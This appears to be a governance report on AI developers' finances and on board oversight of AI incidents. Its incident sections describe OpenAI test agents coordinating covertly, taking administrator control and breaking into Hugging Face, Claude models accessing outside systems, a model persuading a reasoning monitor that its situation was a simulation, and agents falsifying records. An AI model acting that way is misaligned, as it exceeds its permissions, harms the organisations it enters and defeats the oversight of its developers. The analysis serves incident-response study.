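A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Say an investor lends a company $100 million and can convert the loan into 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $50 billion, the investor's claim is worth $500 million. The company treats the claim as a debt, so it records a loss of $400 million, although no money has left its bank account. Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, and its paper losses rose with it.

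Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the same six months. Its operating result, which leaves out these revaluations, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third.

The revaluation still reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, because the noteholders receive shares for far less than the market price, which leaves everyone else with a smaller part of the company. If Anthropic's value had instead fallen while it still owed the notes, it would have reported a large, misleading gain as its business got worse. A finance committee should therefore look at cash and operating profit before net profit.

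### Customers who pay by use

Anthropic doesn't seem to depend on one or two buyers. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, and around 250 of them spent at least $10 million, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). But 79% of its revenue comes from usage-based charges, so customers can cut their spending without waiting for a contract to end. Anthropic has made commitments that run until 2045 and relies on customers to fund them, even though those customers may be free to leave next month.

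These customers could also change their habits at the same time. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products, including its coding tool Claude Code, is close to saturation. Anthropic warned investors that customers might move to cheaper or open-source models.

Cutting research would not help much in a slump. Serving customers took only $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Stopping that work would free up computing capacity, but the company would still owe most of the fixed payments. Managers might then want to sell the capacity at a discount, or release a model early to fill it.

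Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in nine months. These customers probably include other AI laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. The employees who decide whether to cut off such customers should not report to the head of sales.

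### Suppliers that are also shareholders

At the offering price, Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Both sell computing power to Anthropic. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or sell computing power, bought another $26 billion of shares when Anthropic listed, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

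Some of that money will return to the investors as payment for chips and data centres. The shares and the computers are both real, so this isn't improper, but it makes the boom harder to judge. A supplier that has invested in Anthropic can report its sales to the company as revenue and the rise in the value of its stake as profit. Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion pretax gain on its stake in the third quarter of 2025, as NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports. If Anthropic's growth stalled, these suppliers could lose sales and investment gains together, and they would be less able to lend it more money.

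Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build models that compete with Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. For example, a cloud provider short of chips might give its own models priority over Claude.

Nasdaq requires a company's audit committee or another independent group of directors to review deals with related parties, which include holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares. The rule may not cover Amazon and Google, because most of their Anthropic shares are non-voting, but the audit committee should review their contracts anyway.

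Anthropic's financing from Broadcom would become more expensive when Anthropic was least able to pay. *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (UA.News, 2026) describes a March 2026 deal under which Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of lease payments with convertible notes instead of cash. The notes pay 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so $1 billion of notes would buy almost $1.18 billion of shares. Finance staff who test a fall in revenue should also raise the interest rate in that test.

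Broadcom has also guaranteed part of a $63 billion deal in which banks and investors pay for Broadcom equipment and a new company leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warned that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

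Anthropic disclosed in November that its partners may also fail to raise the money they need to buy chips. That could leave Anthropic short of compute even though it had signed enough contracts.

### How long the chips last

A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them. If the chips cost $60 billion, the yearly expense is $10 billion over six years or $20 billion over three. The company pays the same cash either way, but assuming six years makes its reported profit $10 billion higher in each of the first three years.

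Large companies disagree about how long to assume servers will last. In their annual reports for 2024, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the speed of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years. An audit committee should ask which chips the engineers have retired and how old those chips were.

A company that leases chips also risks owing payments on them after they are out of date. Anthropic has about $125.2 billion of payments due under five-year equipment leases. If the chips were out of date after three years and the payments were even, it would still owe about $50 billion for the last two. But Anthropic says customers have wanted more compute than it could supply, and while that lasts, even old, slow chips can earn money.

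Lenders charge more interest when they bear the risk that used chips will sell for less than expected. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes another Broadcom-backed deal with two groups of lenders. The first has Broadcom's guarantee and earns 5.75%. The second has no guarantee, is repaid last, and earns 8.5%. The extra interest partly compensates the second group for the resale risk. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA says this risk is greater for the chips Broadcom makes for Google than for Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them.

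### OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta

OpenAI's board has to approve spending plans that keep changing. In November 2025, Sam Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Part of its capacity comes from Stargate, a $500 billion project whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Anthropic expects about $447.5 billion of its commitments to come due before the end of 2030. That figure comes from signed agreements, while OpenAI's $600 billion is a target it can revise again.

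Alphabet and Meta spend on a similar scale but have large advertising businesses to pay for it. *Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Alphabet raised its planned capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, about half of its 2025 revenue. In January 2026, Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion, around 60% of its 2025 revenue.

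Companies that build their own data centres can order fewer chips next year if demand disappoints, which is harder for a developer with ten-year contracts. They still have to absorb the cost of whatever they have built. Adding their spending plans to Anthropic's commitments would double-count part of total AI spending, because some of the chips Alphabet buys are for Anthropic's use.

### Companies that buy AI

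Companies that deploy AI risk much smaller sums, but they often can't tell whether the spending achieved anything. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before.

This is weak evidence that AI doesn't pay, since costs come before benefits and companies estimate the effect themselves. Benefits can also fail to show up in the accounts. An insurer whose staff save 20 minutes on every claim doesn't gain financially unless it handles more claims, hires fewer people or keeps customers who would have left. Before a large purchase, the finance committee should agree on which figure the system should change and by when. It should also keep one team off the new system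 for a few months as a comparison.

Usage-based bills are hard to budget for. Anthropic told investors that its net revenue retention was about 900%, which means a group of existing customers spent about nine times as much in the latest quarter as in the same quarter a year earlier. Lower prices may not stop bills from growing. Anthropic says its September model, Opus 5.5, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, but a company that used it for three times as many tasks would still pay about 80% more.

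A deployer can give each department a monthly spending limit, with an alert when the department has spent half of it. An automatic cut-off at the limit suits internal experiments, but for a system that serves customers, someone with authority should decide whether to pay more or switch it off.

Lock-in makes a supplier's price increase or outage more harmful. A company that has spent a year writing instructions for one model, connecting it to its databases and testing the results must repeat much of that work to change supplier. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of business spending on direct access to language models. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its most capable models for several weeks while it reworked their safeguards (Hindustan Times, 2026). A careful supplier may have to do this, so deployers should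 occasionally run important tasks on a second model to check that they could switch.

### What insurance covers

Many business insurance policies predate modern AI and don't mention it, so they sometimes cover it by accident. Insurers have started to remove this coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader clause for policies that protect directors and professionals. It excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

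With a clause like Berkley's, directors accused of misleading investors about AI might have no insurance for their legal costs. They would depend on the company to pay, and a bankrupt company may be unable to. The general counsel should compare the policy's wording at each renewal and tell the board about any new AI exclusion, because a broker's summary of price and coverage limits could leave it out.

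Insurers worry most about many losses happening at once. Fires at different factories are mostly independent, so premiums from the factories that didn't burn pay for the one that did. But a faulty AI model may cause the same mistake at thousands of companies on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a failure that led to 10,000 claims at once.

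The insurance that AI developers can buy is small compared with what they might owe. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks. In the same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites.

A catastrophe could cost far more than that, and Anthropic warned investors that insurance might not be available for it. Its prospectus describes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups has also sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. That allegation could also affect insurance coverage, because liability policies generally exclude harm that the company expected or intended.

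Shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a model caused $5 trillion of damage, a developer worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt and the victims would bear most of the rest. A finance committee that looks only at the company's own losses would treat this disaster as no worse than one that cost $1 trillion, so another committee needs to consider such a risk too.

### What companies tell investors

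Companies can also lose money by exaggerating what their AI does, a practice often called AI washing. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about using AI. A year later prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing much of the work by hand.

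Shareholders who bought at an inflated price can sue for their own losses, whereas damages in an oversight suit go to the company. These shareholders generally have to show that the company misstated an important fact, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Courts tend to dismiss suits over vague optimism, such as a claim that AI will transform a business, which is hard to prove false. A claim that AI settles 90% of customer complaints without human help is easy to check, so someone other than the marketing team should keep the evidence for every such number.

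The rules are stricter for a prospectus. Investors who sue over an important error in one usually don't have to prove intent, and the directors are personally liable unless they made a reasonable investigation. Anthropic's directors therefore had good reason to check its compute commitments closely. Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in its first confidential filing, five confidential amendments and the public version of 26 October, according to The National Law Review. It completed the table on 2 November, about two weeks before pricing its shares, which gave investors little time to work out what the figures meant.

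Anthropic listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages. Such a list protects a company only if it discloses what has already happened. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company may mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. Anthropic seems to have learned this lesson, since it begins its first risk factor by admitting that its models "have in the past behaved" in unintended ways. Many S&P 500 companies now disclose AI as a risk, and some have probably had AI failures that they still describe as hypothetical. An audit committee can compare the risk factors in the annual report with the company's incident log before approving the report.

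### What a finance committee can and can't work out

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the following twelve months. A finance committee could use these figures to work out whether the company can pay its bills over that year. Anthropic could meet those commitments from its savings without the money from its listing, although it also has salaries and other costs to cover.

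The committee can also estimate how much Anthropic needs to grow. Spreading $447.5 billion evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2030 gives about $105 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure costs were 58% of revenue. To keep that share, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year, or 2.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its revenue grew by a much larger multiple in the past year, but if growth slows, these costs could exceed 58% of revenue in the later years.

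Directors can't tell from the figures whether customers will want that much more AI, whether today's chips will still be worth running in 2030, or how suppliers would behave in a crisis. Amazon, for example, might insist on full payment, or it might accept less to protect the value of its shares in Anthropic. Any estimate of the size of a liability claim after a catastrophe is close to a guess.

A finance committee also can't decide whether a safer model is worth a late launch, since much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. But it can ask finance staff how many months the company could delay its next model and still pay all its fixed bills. They should calculate this before anyone signs a large compute contract and again each quarter, so that directors considering a delay already know how long a delay the company can afford.

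## How AI incidents reach directors

Directors may know how long a delay their company can withstand, but they will consider a delay only if somebody tells them something has gone wrong. The news usually starts with an engineer or an automated alert and passes through several people before it reaches the board.

### From an abnormal event to a board decision

Suppose a supermarket's AI agent orders stock from suppliers. One night it logs in to a supplier's payroll database, which it has no permission to use. Six things should then happen:

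- **Detection.** A monitoring tool flags the login.
- **Recognition.** The engineer on duty realises that the login matters and is not a harmless glitch.
- **Classification.** She records how serious it is and what kind of incident it is, such as a security breach or a privacy breach. Her choice affects which team takes over and how quickly.
- **Escalation.** That team tells an executive who can switch the agent off.
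- **Notice to directors.** The executive or the general counsel tells the chair of the responsible board committee, who decides whether it should meet.
- **Disclosure.** The company tells the supplier, any regulator with a right to know, and sometimes the public.

Directors hear about a serious incident only if the first five steps all work. If each step works nine times out of ten, independently of the others, directors will hear about 59% of serious incidents. Real failures tend to cluster, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows why fewer steps are better. Disclosure need not wait for the directors, since the supplier should change its passwords that night.

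### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report on the incident.

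| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation; on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and took it offline |
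| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice |
| 17 July | The day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stop the evaluation and, a day later, to identify OpenAI's agents as the likely attackers |

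OpenAI identified its agents 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the first sighting. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI detected problems in May, June and early July, but failed to recognize their significance and escalate them. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using an internal system as a message board. OpenAI concedes that eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what the messages meant. The evaluations therefore probably restarted without anyone senior considering the most important fact, that supposedly isolated agents were working together.

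Treating the event as a security incident in July made this worse. Staff removed the credentials the agents had used, closed the known weaknesses and warned the software's developer. These steps would have been sensible against an outside intruder, but this intruder was a model that OpenAI was about to test again. A safety team might have asked why the agents were behaving this way and whether they would try again. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed.

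The June advice probably looked better at the time than it does in hindsight. The evaluation measured how well models could hack, so an alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working. Odd behaviour may also have become familiar. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The coalition argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That seems right for the restart, because staff had found a serious compromise by then, but it is less clear for the first sighting in May.

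Detection also failed during the attack. OpenAI had tools that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

METR did not examine why staff let the evaluation continue, because OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes were outside the agreed scope. Its researchers concentrated on what the agents did and on the period from 7 to 13 July. The account of the human decisions therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigators to be able to interview staff. A board committee could insist on such interviews when it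 commissions a review.

### When the Safety and Security Committee knew

OpenAI does not appear to have said when its Safety and Security Committee, the nonprofit committee that can halt a release, first heard about the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, dated 21 July and updated later, that it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls. On 24 July a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The committee therefore knew about the attack by 24 July.

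It is unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the May sighting, the June alert or the compromise that staff found on 5 July. The technical report describes the committee's role in general terms and gives no date for any briefing. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, receives the papers of the board of OpenAI's business, so he should have seen any warning that managers gave that board in June. But this access is of little use if managers tell neither board.

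The committee had little chance of catching the problem in May, when it was one odd observation among many. Its best opportunity came between 5 and 7 July. If staff had needed to notify Kolter before restarting, he could have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. An honest search would have found both the May sighting and the June alert. The committee could then have asked for a delay, although it is uncertain whether its powers cover testing. It would have had to act before its next scheduled meeting, which would have been too late.

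### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff started reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. An outside partner had built the test environment, which was mistakenly connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

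Anthropic notified the partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the breaches. Anthropic took about three months to detect the first breach, but told the public six days after identifying all three.

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth breach, from January, that the company's earlier search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

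Detection was the step that failed. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outsiders ran. It monitored some risky tests in real time, but generally checked only a sample of records afterwards.

No employee had seen the breach, so Anthropic's safety and risk committee could not have spotted it. But the committee could have found the gap in monitoring by asking for a list of every place where models ran without their usual safeguards and who was monitoring each one. Directors can also ask whether an incident reported by a competitor could have happened at their own company. Once Anthropic's staff looked into that question, they answered it within two days.

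Anthropic also changed how it classified the breaches. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. The first notice to directors should therefore state what staff don't yet know, and directors should expect a corrected version.

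Outsiders know little about how news of the breaches spread within Anthropic. The company did not say in its July statement when its directors or the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust learned of them. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a September letter that Anthropic had not fully answered his questions about its rules for escalating incidents to leadership. He had also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July.

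### The Medicare case

In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the government was told on 10 September 2026 about access that had taken place on 18 June, 84 days earlier. OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the attack on it began.

Those two dates alone don't establish which step failed. If the company involved first discovered the access in September, detection failed, as it did at Anthropic, and a board committee could have helped only by asking for an earlier search. If staff knew in July, escalation or disclosure failed. A committee could have caught that by requiring staff to tell it about any access to a government system within a day.

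After any serious incident, a company should publish four dates: when the event happened, when an employee or monitoring tool first noticed something, when a senior executive learned of it, and when a director learned of it. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has given the first two in detail, but not the date a director learned of it.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Deployers can miss incidents that need no technical skill to recognise. From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier theft. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of failing to test the system's accuracy or track false matches. Staff received instructions from the system to watch people, and they followed customers, searched them or ordered them to leave.

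According to the regulator, Rite Aid's facial recognition system produced more than 900 alerts over five days for supposed matches to a single image. The alerts came from over 130 shops, from New York to Seattle, which one person could not have visited in that time. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had used the technology in only a limited number of shops, but it accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

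The company had evidence of the problem in its own alerts but didn't recognize it. Each shop saw a few alerts, and it seems nobody responsible for the whole system was counting them. An audit or risk committee could have caught this without understanding the software, by asking each quarter how many matches were wrong. Managers would have had to admit that they didn't know.

### Legal deadlines

California, New York and the European Union set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to governments. The table covers the rules for developers of the most capable models.

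| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

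OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, a day after it linked its agents to the attack, which was faster than any of these deadlines for a cyberattack. If the deadlines had run from the June alert, the Code's five days would have ended on 2 July and California's 15 days on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after it identified the breaches, but more than three months after the earliest one. Telling a victim or the public does not by itself satisfy a duty to report to a government, but these cases show that whether a company meets a deadline can depend on which event the deadline is counted from.

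A company that is slow to recognise an incident therefore gets more time to report it. In the Medicare case, 84 days would be far too long if the developer understood the incident in June, but might break none of these deadlines if the developer didn't understand it until September.

The laws also define incidents narrowly. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That provision might apply, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. A cautious lawyer would have reported the attack, but the public may never know whether OpenAI did, because California keeps individual reports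 confidential.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or lending, to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. An organization that uses such a system and identifies a serious incident will have to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems until at least December 2027. American listed companies must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

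None of these deadlines requires anyone to tell the board. A board can partly fix this by requiring the general counsel to send the responsible committee a copy of every incident report on the day the company files it. The board should also set its own reporting deadline, counted from the first alert, because the legal deadlines may not start running until weeks later.

### Triggers that don't depend on judgment

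A fixed trigger requires staff to pass on certain facts whether or not they think the facts are serious. A developer's board might adopt these:

| Event | Who must hear | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a network or system that staff had closed to it | Heads of safety and security | 1 hour |
| The same kind of event happens again within 90 days | Chief executive and committee chair | 24 hours |
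| A model gains administrator control of a company system | Committee chair | 24 hours, and before anyone restarts the work |
| A model enters another organisation's systems | Committee chair and that organisation | Same day |
| Safety staff and an executive disagree about stopping a model | Committee chair, who receives both views | 24 hours |

Under the first rule, OpenAI's heads of safety and security would have heard about the May sighting. The June alert would have counted as a repeat, so Kolter would have heard by 28 June, 13 days before agents broke into Hugging Face. Before the evaluations restarted, he would also have heard about the compromise that staff found on 5 July. Rules are easy to write for a known case, but the next incident may not match any line in the table, so staff still need permission to escalate on judgment alone.

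Triggers for reporting AI incidents to directors should depend on facts that can be checked without relying on the model's explanation. Anthropic tested new monitoring tools that read models' reasoning and found that they would have missed its most worrying breach, because the model's output repeatedly described the situation as a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. A rule based on whether the model had connected to an outside computer would have avoided this problem.

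OpenAI is developing severity-based triggers that would cover attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and evasion of another company's security. It also plans to set out who can pause work and who can approve a restart. These changes address the failures in June and July, but the published outline does not specify which incidents must go to the SSC or how soon.

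OpenAI now also expects staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. The new rule would apply to a similar alert only if OpenAI rated it among the most severe, so the committee should approve the rating criteria.

### A direct line to directors

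Safety staff also need a way to reach the committee's chair without an executive's permission. SB 53 requires large developers to let employees report serious dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly schedule is useful for problems that develop slowly but not for an attack, because a report filed on 27 June might not have reached a director until late September.

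A better arrangement gives the heads of safety and security the chair's phone number, names a second director in case the chair is unavailable, and requires an answer within a day. The chair can ask the chief executive for a response, request an outside opinion or call a meeting, and she doesn't have to take the caller's side. Unless the call concerns executives' own conduct, the company should tell them about it so that they can correct any mistakes.

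A direct line would probably not have helped on 27 June, because the on-call staff did not think the evaluation had to stop. A direct line helps when an employee sees a danger that a manager dismisses, but fixed triggers are more useful when nobody has recognised the danger.

### The cost of false alarms

Serious incidents are rare, so even an accurate monitoring tool produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 1,000,000 tests a month, of which 10 involve dangerous behaviour. The tool catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless tests. Staff receive about 1,009 alerts, fewer than 1% of them real, and a board that asked to see every alert would soon stop reading them.

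Pausing may still be worthwhile. If each pause costs $200,000 and each missed incident costs $100 million, the developer saves money by pausing whenever more than one alert in 500 is real. In this example, about one in 112 alerts is real. This calculation optimistically assumes that a pause prevents the whole loss, but it also leaves out harm to people outside the company. Stopping one test should cost far less than $200,000, while stopping a large training run could cost much more, so staff should stop only as much work as is needed to contain the danger.

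OpenAI's experience suggests that waiting to stop an evaluation can also disrupt research. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Stopping one evaluation in late June would almost certainly have been less disruptive, but a fair comparison would include every harmless evaluation that the same rule would have stopped.

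People who get frequent false alarms also learn to dismiss real ones. At Anthropic, automated tools flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes wrongly rejected the warnings as false positives, so some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss.

A board can limit the burden on directors by having staff handle most alerts and escalate only those that meet a trigger. If the committee chair receives 30 notices in a quarter and none leads to action, the committee should narrow the triggers. If she receives no notices, she should ask whether staff are classifying events just below the threshold. Internal audit can check for this each quarter by reviewing a random sample of dismissed alerts and every incident that someone downgraded.

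## Pressures on directors and on AI governance staff

Reporting rules help only if directors have the time and knowledge to use the reports, and if staff are willing to write frank ones. Directors and staff face different pressures, but each group's pressures can make the other's worse.

### Directors' time and expertise

Most outside directors work part-time, and many have demanding jobs elsewhere. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) cites a survey in which 71% of directors named AI as the capability their board most needs to strengthen.

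Few boards seem to have written rules on AI. Diligent Institute's *A pulse check on AI in the boardroom* (2025) found that 22% had adopted formal policies on AI governance, ethics or risk. Another 31% had discussed the subject without adopting a policy, 29% planned to discuss it, and 19% had no plans to. Diligent polled a select group of American directors in August 2025, so the figures are rough and probably out of date.

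*The Board's AI Moment* (2026), a survey of 772 directors and executives worldwide by the consulting firm Protiviti, found that 26% of boards discussed AI at every meeting. NACD found that a much higher share set aside agenda time for AI, but its figure also counts boards that discuss AI only once a year.

Directors may also overrate what they know. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), which surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors, found that boards were confident in their understanding of AI and favoured faster adoption. Chief executives were less convinced that boards understood it, and worried that hype was distorting directors' judgment. Chief executives have an interest in saying this, but the survey suggests that boards don't always restrain AI adoption.

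One remedy is to recruit directors who know AI. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports that 37% of S&P 500 companies now cite AI experience for at least one director, up from 11% in 2022. Only 5% of all directors have such experience, so a board with an AI expert usually has only one, and companies can overstate a director's experience. There seems to be no good evidence yet that these directors prevent harm.

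Recruiting a new director also requires an open board seat. In PwC's *Board underperformance is at a breaking point* (2025), 55% of directors said that at least one colleague should be replaced, but collegiality often kept boards from acting.

The evidence is better for limiting how many boards a director can join. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2006) found that large American companies where most outside directors sat on three or more boards were less profitable than others, and less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results.

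### Do boards that discuss AI more get better returns?

In Protiviti's survey, 63% of organisations with high returns from AI had boards that discussed it at every meeting, compared with 13% of those with low returns. The press release *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) says that boards with AI as a standing item are "significantly more likely to achieve strong returns". That wording suggests that the discussions produce the returns, which the survey can't show.

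Respondents rated their own organisation's returns on a scale from "still early days" to "transformative". They also reported how often the board discussed AI, and someone proud of an AI programme may overstate both.

Earning money from AI could also lead boards to pay more attention to it, because the company has more to tell them. The low-return group, 55% of the sample, includes companies that have barely started with AI and may have little to discuss. Industry and size matter too. In technology, media and telecommunications, 55% of boards discussed AI at every meeting, as did four in ten boards of large organisations, and such companies might report higher returns whatever their boards did.

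The percentages imply that about 200 respondents had boards that discussed AI at every meeting, and that only about 88 of them reported high returns. A better test would follow the same companies for several years, take returns from their accounts, and check whether the agenda changed before the returns did. A standing agenda item on AI takes little effort and may well improve oversight, but boards shouldn't adopt it to raise returns.

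### Information, business ties and founders

Boards depend on managers even to learn about AI. In Protiviti's survey, 46% of respondents said their boards relied on regular management briefings to build their knowledge, and 34% mentioned guest speakers and outside advisers. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey of 92 public and 14 private companies, also found that boards mostly built their AI knowledge through management briefings and education.

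Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, suggests that directors could use AI tools to analyse information themselves and depend less on executives. She works for a company that sells services to boards, and she argues the point without offering evidence. An AI tool can find contradictions in the board papers, but directors would still depend on managers to include any failed tests.

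In a June 2026 survey of 104 American directors, Nolen (2026), in *Board AI use rises*, found that 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, while 54% said their company had no guidance for directors on using it. A director who uploads board papers to a consumer chatbot may expose confidential information. A committee that hires its own technical adviser gets information that management doesn't control, though nobody appears to have measured how much this helps with AI oversight.

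Outside business ties are harder to manage because the people who know AI best often work for its suppliers or customers. A board can adopt a stricter independence test than the stock exchange's and require directors with a tie to leave the room for related votes. The evidence that board independence helps in general is weak. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black (2002) found that large American companies with more independent boards did not perform better in the long run. But they measured financial performance, and independence may matter more for mission risk.

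Founders who control most of the votes can replace directors who resist them. The usual remedy is to set a date when the founders' special shares lose their extra votes. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported in 2018 that investors valued companies that had set an end date more highly than companies whose founders kept such shares forever. This finding about share prices provides little evidence about safety.

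### Shareholders' votes

Shareholders could press boards to oversee AI better, but so far they have applied little pressure. Henderson and Smith report that directors received 96% support on average in 2026, and that chairs of audit, risk and technology committees received 97%. A director responsible for AI is therefore very unlikely to lose a seat over it.

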